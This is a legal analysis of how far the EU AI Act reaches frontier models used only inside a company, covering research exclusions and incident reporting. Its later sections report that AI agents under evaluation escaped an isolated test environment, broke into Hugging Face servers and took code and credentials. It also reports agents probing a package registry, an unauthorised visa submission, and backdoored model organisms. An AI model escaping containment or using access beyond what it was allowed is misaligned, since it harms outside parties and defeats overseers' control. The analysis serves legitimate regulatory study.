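The European Commission appears not to have revised its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) since publishing them on 18 July 2025. In May 2026 the official page still offered only that text. The law firm Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) dates guidelines on general-purpose AI to 28 April 2026 in one place and 18 July 2026 in another. These dates are probably mistakes, because the content it describes matches the 2025 text and the second date differs from that text's publication date only in the year.

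### The case for covering internal models

Apollo Research relies on the integration rule. It argues that frontier developers normally build a model into a system with the tools and permissions their staff need, rather than giving staff the bare model, so the model counts as placed on the market by the time it is deployed internally. The European Commission's service desk for the AI Act gives some support to the first step of this argument. It explains that an AI agent typically contains a general-purpose model and is also a system, usually because it has an interface, so both sets of rules apply to agents.

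Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, also argues that the Act may cover models that are never publicly released, and that companies cannot assume otherwise. She wrote after the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI, an internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in the break-in. Andrš considers the question especially important for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems create new versions of themselves, because this often happens through internal deployment.

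Zhang Ying's Huxiu article *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* ("When 'unreleased AI models' enter the law's field of view", 2026) is more sceptical. Zhang argues that three definitions together make placing on the market a precondition for the duties on models. The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market; a provider is someone who places a model on the market; and placing on the market means the first supply in the Union. Zhang sees room to argue about whether the duties reach unreleased models, but calls the result a structural gap and attributes it to legislators who had finished models in mind.

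This is a fair account of the articles, so the dispute is about how much recital 97 can add to them.

### Objections to the integration rule

One objection is that the internal-process exception removes most own use from the integration rule. The words "in any case" suggest that the exception overrides the sentence before it, and most own use is internal. The integration rule would still have some effect even if it never covered own use, because a company also puts a system into service when it supplies the system directly to an outside deployer for first use.

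But the drafters exempted purely internal processes only if they meet two further conditions, which would have been unnecessary if internal use were always outside the Act. The exception therefore narrows the integration rule for own use but does not remove it.

A subtler objection concerns the purpose of the integration rule. Under the recital, the duties on the model should "continue to apply" once it is part of a system. "Continue" suggests that the duties applied already, and that the drafters wanted to stop providers from escaping them by building the model into an application, for example by offering it to the public only through a chatbot. The drafters probably had mainly such cases in mind, but the rule's wording is wider and expressly includes systems that a provider puts into service.

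The most serious difficulty is that a recital cannot extend an article. In *Nilsson* (1998), the Court of Justice held that a preamble cannot justify departing from a law's provisions or interpreting them in a way clearly contrary to their wording. A rule that deems a model to be on the market when nobody outside the company has received it seems to belong in an article. The legislators could have put it in one, since they included own use in the definition of "putting into service".

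The Commission can answer that the recital interprets the articles without contradicting them. Making a model available means supplying it "for distribution or use on the Union market", and elsewhere the Act uses "supply" to cover a company supplying a system to itself. The definition of downstream provider in Article 3(68) also includes companies that build a system around a model "provided by themselves", so the legislators evidently thought that a company could provide a model to itself. The phrase "on the Union market" remains a difficulty, because it hardly describes a company using a model inside its own office in Dublin.

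On balance, a court could accept the integration rule for own use in the Union, since the recital is specific and the articles do not clearly exclude it. It might still hesitate to uphold a large fine, because a company could argue that such a penalty needs a clear basis in binding text. Fines for model providers can reach 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

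The question may not reach a court soon, because a developer and the AI Office could settle the status of an internal model in private. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, a report by a civil-society project, says that the Office has mostly relied on technical dialogues with companies. The Office expects to continue these dialogues after August 2026 and to use its formal powers when voluntary discussions are not enough.

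### When an internal process is essential

The Act does not define "essential". Suppose the internal agent writes half the code of a product the developer sells. If the test is whether the company could manage without the model, the developer can argue that its engineers used to write all the code by hand and could do so again. If the test is whether the company could provide the product without the process, the process is clearly essential, because someone has to write the code.

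The wording favours the test based on the process, because in both the recital and the guidelines "essential" describes the processes, not the model's contribution to them. This test is also easier to apply. If the model itself had to be essential, nobody could name the date on which the duties began, because the model would become essential gradually, as engineers lost practice and the code grew beyond what they could manage.

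Product code also falls outside the exception for a simpler reason, since a process is hardly "purely internal" if customers receive its result. An agent that summarises meetings or plans the canteen menu falls within the exception. Most internal tools are between these cases. For example, an agent that only reviews code for security holes writes nothing that customers receive, but a company that sells software arguably cannot do without security review.

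Training the next model is harder to classify. The agent might design experiments, write training code and produce data for its successor. If the developer intends to sell the successor, this work seems essential for providing it. The developer could object that "providing" covers only products it already offers, not research on future ones. But that exemption would be too broad. It would also cover most of the code for the next version of an existing product, and a company has to keep developing its products to continue providing them.

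The developer has a better argument if the successor will also stay inside the company, because the work then does not lead to any product for third parties. Several generations of internal models, each helping to build the next, could remain within the exception until the developer decided to sell one. This is the kind of recursive self-improvement that concerns Andrš, and the essential-process test covers it less clearly than it covers an agent that fixes bugs in a commercial app. For models with systemic risk, the sentence requiring that they "always" be subject to the relevant obligations would close this gap. Developers could also invoke the Act's research exclusions.

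The condition about people's rights can also rule out the exception. A tool that ranks employees for promotion affects their rights even if the employer's products have nothing to do with AI. The effect of an ordinary assistant is less clear. If it searches staff emails for a document, it processes personal data, and data protection is a fundamental right in the EU. If that were enough, almost every general assistant would affect somebody's rights, and the exception would almost never apply. An authority would therefore probably look for something more serious than incidental processing.

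The duties apply to the whole model, not to each use of it. A developer whose staff use one model for everything cannot avoid them by pointing to its harmless uses if one important use is essential or affects people's rights. Frontier developers tend to be in this position because they sell software and use their best models to write it.

### Models that the developer releases later

A developer that plans to release a model in the EU has duties well before the release. Under Article 52(1), the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after a model meets the threshold for presumed systemic risk or it becomes known that it will. The European Commission points out that developers allocate computing power in advance, so they can estimate the total before the large pre-training run, the long first stage of training that builds a model's general abilities. If the estimate exceeds 10^25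 operations, the two weeks start then.

The developer must give the estimate in the notification, to two significant figures, and explain how it was reached. A developer whose estimate is below the threshold must monitor its use of computing power in case the model crosses the threshold later. The Commission can therefore learn of a frontier model before training begins.

In Article 52, "provider" must include a developer that intends to place the model on the market. If the term covered only developers that had already done so, as a literal reading suggests, the duty to notify that a model "will" meet the threshold would be almost pointless, because developers have usually finished most of the training by the time they release a model. Article 54 supports the broader reading, as it requires developers outside the EU to appoint a representative before they place a model on the market.

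It is less clear whether Article 55 applies during development. According to recital 97, the duties apply once the model is on the market. On that view, a developer has no enforceable duty under Article 55 before release, but must be able to show a proper risk assessment on the day of release.

The Commission takes a wider view, in which a model's lifecycle begins at the start of the large pre-training run. Providers of models with systemic risk must continuously assess and reduce the risks throughout that lifecycle, with more thorough work at regular intervals and before key decisions. Internal deployment is presumably a key decision, although the guidelines do not mention it. The duties begin as soon as the model meets the criteria for systemic risk, and contesting the classification does not suspend them.

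Article 55 partly supports the Commission's position, because it covers risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its placing on the market and use. Recital 114 also calls for evaluations, particularly before a model is first placed on the market.

The difference between the two views matters if a model causes a serious incident during internal use, three months before its planned release. On the Commission's view, the developer must report the incident without undue delay. On the narrower view, it has no duty to report until release, and never has one if it cancels the release because of the incident. The Commission's view makes more sense, because the narrower view would miss some of the most important cases, where an incident is bad enough to stop a release.

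The Commission's broad concept of a model also prevents a developer from arguing that its staff used a different model from the one it sold. All development by the same provider after the large pre-training run is part of the same model's lifecycle, so an early snapshot, a version with fewer safeguards and the final product are one model.

The lifecycle duties might even apply to some large models that a developer never releases. Developers often train a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, a technique called distillation, and then sell only the smaller model. The Commission lists distillation among the techniques that make it difficult to distinguish one model from another. If the smaller model did not have a large pre-training run of its own, the two could be stages of one model, and releasing the smaller one would then subject the larger one to the duties as well. If it did, the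 larger one is probably a separate, unreleased model. The guidelines do not settle this, and a developer would certainly dispute that the two are one model.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted to help providers comply with the Act, contains more detailed measures. Its Safety and Security chapter is for providers of models with systemic risk. Signatories write a framework for managing these risks, carry out lighter evaluations at chosen points in the model's lifecycle, and complete a full risk assessment before placing the model on the market. They can time the lighter evaluations by training compute, stage of development or who has access, so a signatory could easily include the day its staff start using the model. According to the European Commission, the chapter also covers autonomous capabilities and the use of models as agents.

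### Models that the developer never intends to release

None of these early duties clearly binds a developer that intends to keep a model inside the company and outside the Union. Article 52 places the notification duty on the "relevant provider". A developer that plans to release a model can count as a provider before the release, but the argument for this depends on the planned release. According to Recital 112, notification helps the AI Office anticipate the placing on the market of models with systemic risk, which also suggests that the duty covers only developers that plan a release.

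The Commission's General FAQ is not entirely consistent on this point. It first says that providers must notify the Commission "when developing a model with systemic risk", which could include any such model, but later refers to models with systemic risk "to be placed on the EU market". The second description is more specific and fits the definition of provider better.

The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk if it should have been notified of the model. This does not help much either, because designation does not settle whether the model's developer is a provider.

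The Code cannot bring models that are never released under the AI Act's obligations. The European Commission describes it as a voluntary tool that neither creates new obligations nor extends existing ones. A signatory may still choose to apply its risk framework to every model it trains, since running two separate safety procedures would be inconvenient.

A developer that is within the Act only because staff in the Union use its model could also accept that the model exceeds the threshold but argue that it presents no systemic risk because nobody outside the company can use it. The Act defines systemic risk partly by a model's "reach" and requires that its effects can spread at scale across the value chain. A model that stays in one company has little reach and no obvious value chain.

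This defence would probably fail. Systemic risk can also arise from reasonably foreseeable harm to health, safety or society as a whole, and code written by an internal agent can spread to many customers. The Commission also disregards existing or planned mitigations when deciding whether to exempt a model from the classification. Keeping a model inside the company looks like such a mitigation, because it makes misuse by outsiders less likely without changing what the model can do.

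A larger practical problem is that developers often have no settled intention to release a model or keep it internal. A company can train a model, use it for months and then decide whether to release it. A rule that depends on intention encourages such a company to leave the decision open, or at least unrecorded. The AI Office would find the company's intention difficult to check, because it may not know that the model exists until the company notifies it.

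The least artificial solution is to treat the duty as starting when a release in the EU becomes a realistic plan. If the model has already passed the threshold, the developer would have two weeks from that point to notify. Internal emails, customer contracts and launch preparations could show that a company had a plan before it admitted to one. An undecided developer would be wise to notify early, since this takes less effort than a dispute over when it made up its mind.

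### The internal agent in all four variants

In variant A, where everything stays in the United States and the developer does not plan to release the model in the EU, the developer has no duties for the model. The integration rule does not apply, because the developer has not put a system into service in the Union. The developer does not even have to notify the Commission that the model exists, although the model is far above the threshold for presumed systemic risk.

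In variant B, where staff in Dublin use the agent, the Act probably covers the model. The agent writes code and does research for a company that sells AI, so at least part of its work is essential for products. The sentence on systemic risk strengthens the case for coverage. If the Dublin office is an Irish subsidiary, the Commission also has an argument that does not depend on own use, because the American parent has made the model available to a separate legal person in the Union.

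If the Act's rules on general-purpose models applied to a model that is never released, the developer would have to evaluate it, manage its systemic risks and report serious incidents. The developer would also have to publish a summary of the training content, which is strange for a model the public cannot use. The duties on the agent as a system are minor by comparison, and the requirement to watermark its text may not apply to much of its output. Mayer Brown reports that under the Commission's 2026 transparency guidelines, marking may be unnecessary for strictly technical industrial content that only a few professionals see and that stays inside the company.

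These duties would give the developer a strong reason to keep the agent out of Dublin from the start. Removing it later might not be enough, because placing on the market happens only once and the lifecycle, as the Commission understands it, continues afterwards.

In variant C, where only the agent's code reaches the EU, the integration rule does not apply either. The model could then count as placed on the market only through the Commission's example of essential internal processes. The example might cover it, because writing product code is essential for the product and the example does not expressly require use in the Union. But the example is meant to illustrate a definition that requires the developer to supply the model on the Union market, and customers who buy a program do not receive the model that wrote it. The AI Office could use the example to start a conversation with the developer,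 but it would be a poor basis for a fine.

In variant D, the developer releases the model in the EU after its American staff have used it for six months. The Act clearly covers this variant from the day of release. The table compares when each duty would likely start in variants D and B, assuming that a court accepts the integration rule.

| Duty | Variant B: staff in Dublin use the agent | Variant D: release in the EU after six months |
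|---|---|---|
| Notification (Article 52) | Within two weeks of knowing that the model will pass the threshold, if use in Dublin is already planned | Within two weeks of knowing that the model will pass the threshold, if release is already planned |
| Documentation and training summary (Article 53) | By first use in Dublin | By release |
| Representative in the Union (Article 54) | Before first use in Dublin | Before release |
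| Risk management, incident reports and security (Article 55) | During development on the Commission's view; from first use in Dublin on the narrower view | During development on the Commission's view; from release on the narrower view |

During the six months before release, the agent in variant D does the same work in the same American offices as the agent in variant A. If the developer planned the European release from the start, it should have notified the Commission before training, and in the Commission's view it must manage the model's systemic risks throughout the internal use. If the developer decides on a European release only in the fifth month, it does not have to notify the Commission until then, when most of the internal use is over.

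## The AI Act: exclusions for research and development

Even if use by staff in Dublin brings the internal agent within the AI Act, the developer can still argue that the agent is part of its research. The Act has three exclusions for research and development, and each covers something different.

| Exclusion | What it covers | Main condition | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science exclusion, Article 2(6) | AI systems and models, with their output | Scientific research and development is their sole purpose | When they gain another purpose |
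| Development exclusion, Article 2(8) | Research, testing and development of a system or model | The work comes before release or first use and is not real-world testing | On placing on the market or putting into service |
| Model exclusion, Article 3(63) | General-purpose models only | The developer uses the model for research, development or prototyping | On placing on the market |

Pistillo explains that the science exclusion concerns research a company does with an AI system, while the development exclusion concerns research it does on the system. If the internal agent designs experiments, the company is doing research with it, and the development exclusion does not cover that use. If engineers measure how often the agent makes mistakes, they are testing it, and the development exclusion applies until the company puts the agent into service.

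Legal scholars find these provisions hard to apply. Michèle Finck examined them in *In Search of the Lost Research Exemption* (2025). In the University of Tübingen's *New Publication on the AI Act's Research Exemption*, she calls them ambiguous and asks for clearer guidance. Meszaros, Huys and Ioannidis argue in *Challenges in applying the EU AI act research exemptions* (2025) that the exemptions rely on distinctions, such as the one between research and commerce, that may not fit how people now do AI research. Stakeholders have asked the Commission to clarify the exemptions, according to Interoperable Europe's *Guidelines implementing AI Act*, but the Commission appears not to have published guidelines on them.

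### Research for the sole purpose of science

Article 2(6) exempts AI systems and models "specifically developed and put into service for the sole purpose of" scientific research and development. According to recital 25, any other system that may be used for research remains subject to the Act. For example, the provider of a commercial chatbot keeps all its duties under the Act when a biologist uses the chatbot to analyse research data.

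The internal agent seems to fail both parts of this condition. The developer trained the model for many kinds of tasks, not specifically for science, and its staff use the agent to write product code as well as to do research.

A developer might limit the agent to AI research. Recital 25 distinguishes "product-oriented" research from scientific research, and exempts product-oriented research only until the resulting system is placed on the market or put into service. Pistillo infers that the exclusion for scientific research does not cover product-oriented research. An agent that helps build the next commercial model would then fall outside that exclusion, because the company wants the results for a product it will sell. Pistillo's examples of product-oriented research include training methods that fix weaknesses in current systems and ways to use the company's chips more efficiently.

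The conclusion is probably right, although recital 25 supports it less directly than it seems to. Its sentence on product-oriented research concerns research on AI systems, not research done with them. The word "sole" in Article 2(6) supports the conclusion better. If a company uses an agent both to advance knowledge and to improve its next product, the agent has two purposes, even if the experiments are excellent science. Kostov (2026) also reads "sole purpose" as separating science from product-oriented research, and suggests that the exclusion may therefore protect scientific freedom too little.

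A developer could reply that EU data protection law has a broader concept of scientific research. A recital of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) counts technological development, applied research and privately funded research as scientific research. In November 2025, the Commission proposed writing a definition into the GDPR itself. Wyber (2026) writes in *What Counts as Scientific Research?* that this definition could become a reference point for other EU laws. A broad definition would help a company show that its research is scientific, but not that science is the agent's only purpose.

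The company might instead build a separate, research-only agent on the same general-purpose model. Article 2(6) covers "AI systems or AI models", and Pistillo suggests that the word "or" could exempt a system built for science even if the model inside it was not. This reading would not exempt the model itself. Under recital 97's integration rule, the company might have placed the model on the market by building it into the research agent. The company would no doubt object that an exempt system cannot trigger duties for its model, and the Act does not settle the point.

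Recital 109 looks more generous than Article 2(6). It removes the duties on general-purpose models from people who "develop or use" models for scientific research, so a company could apparently qualify by using a model for science, whatever it had built the model for. Pistillo answers that a recital cannot depart from Article 2(6), which requires the model to be both developed and used for research. Developers who reject recital 97 because it goes further than the articles can hardly rely on recital 109 when it does the same in their favour.

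### The comparison with chemicals law

The AI Act defines neither scientific nor product-oriented research, so Pistillo turns to REACH, the EU's 2006 regulation on chemicals, which defines both. (Wyber's statement that no EU instrument defines research in its operative provisions overlooks REACH.)

Under REACH, scientific research and development means experimentation, analysis or chemical research in controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year. In its guidance, the European Chemicals Agency gives laboratory experiments as an example. Product and process orientated research means scientific development related to developing a product or further developing a substance. The agency's examples include improving a production process in a pilot plant or a full-scale factory.

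Pistillo derives two criteria from these definitions: scale and purpose. Applied to AI, they suggest that research is scientific if it is small-scale, takes place in controlled conditions and does not aim to improve the company's products, model capabilities or training methods.

A limit based on scale works poorly for AI. The one-tonne limit restricts how much of a substance could reach people or the environment, but anyone who obtains an AI model can copy it any number of times. A cap on computing power, the obvious substitute for weight, would leave large projects that are plainly scientific outside the research exclusion. Pistillo makes a similar point with the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN, which is one of the biggest research projects in the world but which nobody would call product development.

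Purpose is also an unclear criterion, because general findings often end up in products. An agent might invent a learning method that the company publishes and later uses for its commercial models. Van Eecke and Regenhardt warn in their 2024 commentary on the Act, which Pistillo quotes, that a project with both scientific and practical applications may not qualify for the exemption.

REACH is also more lenient towards product research than the comparison suggests. Article 9 lets a company use a substance for product research for five years without registering it, provided that it notifies the Agency. The AI Act has no similar middle category for an internal system, which is either exempt or subject to whatever duties its use carries.

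The idea of controlled conditions transfers best to AI. In the Agency's guidance, it means measures that limit people's exposure to the substance, such as giving access only to qualified staff. For AI, the equivalent would be an isolated test environment without access to the internet or the company's real code. Article 2(6) does not require such conditions, although it would be sensible to exempt research only where they are met. A court that wanted to add this requirement would have to take it from a law on chemicals.

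### Development before release or first use

Article 2(8) exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on AI systems and models before they are placed on the market or put into service. The work does not have to be scientific, so the exclusion covers ordinary commercial development. Pistillo considers it unclear whether the exclusion includes every stage from planning and pre-training to later fine-tuning. The word "any" suggests it does.

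This exclusion is broader than the one for science, but it is temporary. Under recital 25, a company must still comply with the Act once it puts the resulting system into service. Since putting into service includes own use, the first regular use of the agent in Dublin ends the exclusion for the system, even if the release is a year away.

The exclusion is a problem for the Commission's view that duties on models with systemic risk apply during training, because a developer can argue that Article 2(8) exempts training. The Commission can answer that Articles 52 and 55 specifically concern the time before release, and that a specific rule prevails over a general one. This answer is convincing for notification, which Article 52 clearly requires in advance. It is less convincing for Article 55, because a provider could deal with risks from a model's development even if its duty to do so began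 only at release.

The exclusion in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions, as *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* points out. The Act defines this as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulated environment. Such a test does not count as putting the system into service if the company meets certain conditions, which can include approval from an authority and the participants' consent. Legislators wrote this procedure for high-risk systems, so it suits a tool that ranks employees better than a coding agent. But the definition suggests that a trial on the company's live code is not laboratory testing.

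### The exclusion for models

Article 3(63) is more useful to frontier developers. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they are placed on the market. The research need not be scientific, and the developer need not have built the model for research. Read literally, the exclusion could cover a model that its developer uses for a year to help build its successor, and none of the duties on general-purpose models would then apply.

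Recital 97 contains a narrower version of the exclusion, limited to models whose "sole purpose" before release is research, development and prototyping. A model that also reviews contracts or answers staff questions about holiday pay would not qualify. The exclusion also ends once the model is on the market. If a court accepts that the integration rule covers own use in the Union, that use counts as placing the model on the market and ends the exclusion. Otherwise, the developer hardly needs the exclusion, because it has not placed the model on the market.

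A very broad reading of the exclusion would also defeat the early notification duty in Article 52, because every frontier model is in development before its release. The exclusion therefore cannot cover every model that is merely awaiting release.

Zhang's Huxiu article criticises the legislators for having finished models in mind, and this criticism applies especially to Article 3(63). Frontier developers usually upgrade existing models through further training, so a model still in research can already have the abilities of a finished one and cause the same damage.

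### The view that internal models are still in development

Frontier AI companies can reasonably argue that their internal models are unfinished, because they keep training them and staff who use them discover faults that formal tests miss. Software companies have long tried products on their own employees before selling them, and GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release in 2023. If a company had to meet every duty under the Act before any employee could use a new model, it might test less and release sooner.

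In October 2026, during an EU investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic, lawyers were still disputing how far the Act applied to such models, according to *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026).

Continued training is a weak reason to apply the development exclusion, because a company can develop and use a system at the same time. Companies also keep correcting models they have already sold, and those models are still on the market. If continued training were enough, the exclusion might never end for a frontier system. The test under Article 3(11) is whether the company has supplied the system for first use for its intended purpose. Wernick and Meding (2025), in *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices*, warn researchers that the Act may cover more of their work than they expect. This warning applies at least as much to companies that use their research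 tools to build products.

### Three cases

To study a failure, researchers may train a small model to behave normally until a certain phrase appears in its input. They then give it safety training and check whether the hidden behaviour survives. AI researchers call such a model a "model organism", after the animals that biologists study in laboratories. The science exclusion covers it because the researchers built it for one experiment and use it for nothing else. Pistillo puts research that reverse-engineers a model's internal computations in the same category.

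It is better to apply the exclusion according to the purpose of the model rather than the general aims of its owner. A company that sells AI may use the results of its research to improve its products, but if this indirect benefit ruled out the exclusion, hardly any company could do exempt research. The exclusion would end if the company started using the same model to monitor its commercial systems every day.

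Before releasing a frontier model, a company may test it in an isolated environment to see whether it can break into simulated computer networks. The science exclusion does not apply, because the company built the model to sell it. The development exclusion covers the tests as long as the company has not yet put a system containing the model into service. If the company plans to release the model in the EU, the early duty to notify the Commission still applies.

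The development exclusion in Article 2(8) does not depend on how safe the test is. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face happened during an internal evaluation of hacking ability. Companies must follow other EU laws while they test, but the exclusion exempts even a badly isolated test from the AI Act.

The internal agent in variant B is a frontier model doing daily engineering work. The science exclusion does not apply because the agent has commercial purposes, and the development exclusion stopped applying when the company put the agent into service. The model exclusion is the developer's best remaining argument, but it probably fails too, because the agent writes code for existing products, so research is not the model's sole purpose.

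An agent that only helped to develop the next model would be a harder case, because Article 3(63) also covers commercial development. Whether the exclusion had already ended would then depend on the integration rule.

In variant A, the developer needs no exclusion because nothing happens in the Union. In variant D, the half-year of work by American staff makes it harder to claim that the model was only a prototype, but the system stays outside the Act until the release because nobody uses it in the Union before then.

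### When testing becomes use

Companies often test a model while also using it for work. In describing the Claude Opus 4.6 rollout, Anthropic refers to "provisional internal use and evaluation". For example, an engineer who asks an agent to fix a bug, keeps the fix, and tells the training team that the agent took too long has both used the agent for work and tested it.

When a company uses a system internally while still learning from it, it is better to treat the system as in use. Article 3(11) requires a first use for the intended purpose and makes no exception for uses that the company also learns from. Recital 97 supports the same reading for models, because it excludes them only if research is their sole purpose. Otherwise a company could avoid the Act indefinitely by collecting feedback on every internal tool.

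The most practical evidence is what happens to the output. Engineers are testing the agent if they discard its code after measuring the quality, or compare it with a colleague's code and keep only the colleague's version, but they are relying on the agent once they add its code to the product. Software companies keep detailed records of changes to their code, so the AI Office could often find out when the reliance began. For a research agent, the equivalent is the date the company first based a real training decision on the agent's results.

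This approach is hard on careful companies. If two engineers try the agent on a few real bugs for a week and check every line before accepting it, the company has, on a strict view, put the agent into service on the first day. An authority could reasonably treat a short trial as testing if the company had a written plan, a fixed end date and full human review. But the Act contains no such allowance for a coding agent, so the company would depend on the authority's judgment.

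Frequent updates should not restart the testing period. Otherwise, if the company replaced the model inside the agent every week, it could say that each new version is still under test, and the agent would never count as put into service, even though the staff use the same agent for the same work throughout. The Commission already treats successive versions of a model as one model, and the same approach makes sense for the system around it.

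If an internal agent evaluates its own successor, the agent is in use and the successor is under test, even though both run on the same computers and may differ by only a few weeks of training. The development exclusion can cover the work on the successor, but this does not restore the exclusion for the agent.

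## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had never released the model that played the largest part and did not plan to. The incident was the first real case to raise the questions of how far the AI Act applies to models that stay inside a company and whether its research exclusions protect a developer whose test goes wrong.

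### The break-in

OpenAI was evaluating how well models can find and exploit security weaknesses. It had switched off some of the models' safeguards so that the results would show their full abilities, and it relied on an isolated test environment to contain the models. On 8 July, agents in these evaluations got past the controls and reached the internet.

According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* of 26 August 2026, the agents inferred that Hugging Face might hold answers to their test tasks. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to attack another company, but between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of the platform's production servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also obtained credentials and some internal data.

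Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. On 19 July, an alert led OpenAI staff to investigate. The next day, they connected the company's agents to the break-in and told Hugging Face. OpenAI informed the public on 21 July.

OpenAI had received earlier warnings. In late May, an internal team noticed agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert that staff traced to the same kind of evaluation, but the on-call team advised that it did not need to stop. OpenAI concedes that some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response". If Article 55 applied to these models, the warnings would matter legally because the AI Office could ask whether OpenAI had done enough to reduce the risks before the break-in, as well as whether it reported the break-in properly.

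In its first public statement, *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation*, OpenAI (2026) attributed the break-in to GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". The word "pre-release" suggested a model planned for release to customers, like the one in variant D. A week later, OpenAI added that this model was an internal research prototype it had never intended to release. This changes the legal position considerably, because the argument for duties during training depends on a planned EU release.

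In the August report, OpenAI gives the internal model the "broadest confirmed role" in the incident. The model was about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, and only a few staff used it, for internal research. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to customers, played a smaller part. Its agents ran code on a Hugging Face server and copied some private data into a public dataset.

### Reports to the AI Office

Under Article 55, the provider of a model with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. OpenAI reported the break-in, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* ("OpenAI did not report a security incident", 2026), which is mainly about a different incident. But Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. The Chinese business outlet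 Yicai mentions his complaint in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* ("EU AI regulation enters the 'substantive enforcement' phase", 2026).

It is not obvious that the break-in met the Act's definition of a serious incident. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes the definition in Article 3(49), which covers an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to:

- death or serious harm to a person's health;
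- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights; or
- serious harm to property or the environment.

DLA Piper adds that the Act leaves many of these terms undefined or vague, and that industry has criticised this. The break-in injured nobody, and a platform for sharing AI models is not clearly critical infrastructure. The theft of code and credentials might count as serious harm to property, if "property" includes digital property. If the agents obtained personal data, the break-in might also have infringed data protection law, which protects a fundamental right.

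OpenAI has signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, the Code gives signatories five days to report cybersecurity breaches and fifteen days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. If the five days ran from 20 July, when OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in, they ended on 25 July. But the Code cannot make an incident reportable under the AI Act.

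In September, independent security researchers said that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software packages, in May and had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm that they had tried to exploit a flaw. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had not received a formal report.

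The spokesperson's statement is not a finding that OpenAI broke the law. Euractiv infers that the company may interpret the duty to report narrowly. If OpenAI's account is right, a narrow interpretation is defensible, because the agents harmed nobody. Under that interpretation, however, the AI Office hears of failed attacks only from outsiders, as it apparently did here, or not at all.

Sources conflict on whether OpenAI filed a serious incident report about another incident, in which its agents used a German-language website as an improvised message board. The Next Web and Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, state that it did. Euractiv wrote ten days after Hennis that it had not. Both accounts seem to rely on the same Commission warning that incident reporting is "not just a tick-box", so one side has probably misunderstood what the Commission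 confirmed.

Hennis's point about near misses holds whichever account is right. The AI Act does not mention them, but the Code requires signatories to reassess their whole risk framework if serious incidents or near misses suggest that the risks are no longer acceptable. A failed attack might therefore require a signatory to rethink its safety measures without requiring it to report the attack to the AI Office.

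### The requests for information

The Commission could not enforce the duties on general-purpose models until 2 August 2026, about two weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. The AI Office then sent its first formal requests for information within a month, though news reports differ on the date and the number of companies that received them.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in an interview published on 26 August that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (2026). Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers in the EU, gives the exact date as 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026).

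Virkkunen did not say how many requests about safety the Commission sent. She said they went to some developers of the most advanced models, but not all, because the Commission was already in close contact with several of them. The Commission separately questioned more than 30 companies about copyright.

The safety questions covered how companies protect their models against theft, how much access they give external evaluators, and how they monitor models after release. Constantin reports that on 9 October Virkkunen told the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office, that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

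On the same day, the news agency dpa-AFX reported in *KI-Angriffe* (2026) that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic after several cyberattacks by AI systems. Constantin, summarising a Euronews article, writes that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient. These October articles may describe the August requests or new ones. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission later asked both companies for additional information about the incidents, so there were probably at least two rounds of requests.

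Separately from the OpenAI incident, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during the summer. In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a real US State Department website after a practice version of the form failed to load. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the department processed none of the applications and that Anthropic itself informed the US government.

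The Commission later asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. The question about effects in the EU could become important. A visa form in Washington has no obvious connection to the EU, but if the model that submitted it is also on the EU market, the incident is still evidence of what that model might do in the EU. Article 3(49) does not limit serious incidents to those that happen in the EU.

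### Whether the AI Act applied to the tests

Lawyers disagree about whether the development exclusion in Article 2(8) covered the tests. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) brought the dispute to public attention, and Constantin summarises the sceptics' view that the research exemption places testing outside the Act. MLex (2026) notes that it is unclear how the exclusion's exception for real-world testing applies when a model escapes from a supposedly contained environment and affects real systems.

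An escape probably does not turn a laboratory test into real-world testing, because OpenAI did not intend to test anything on Hugging Face's servers.

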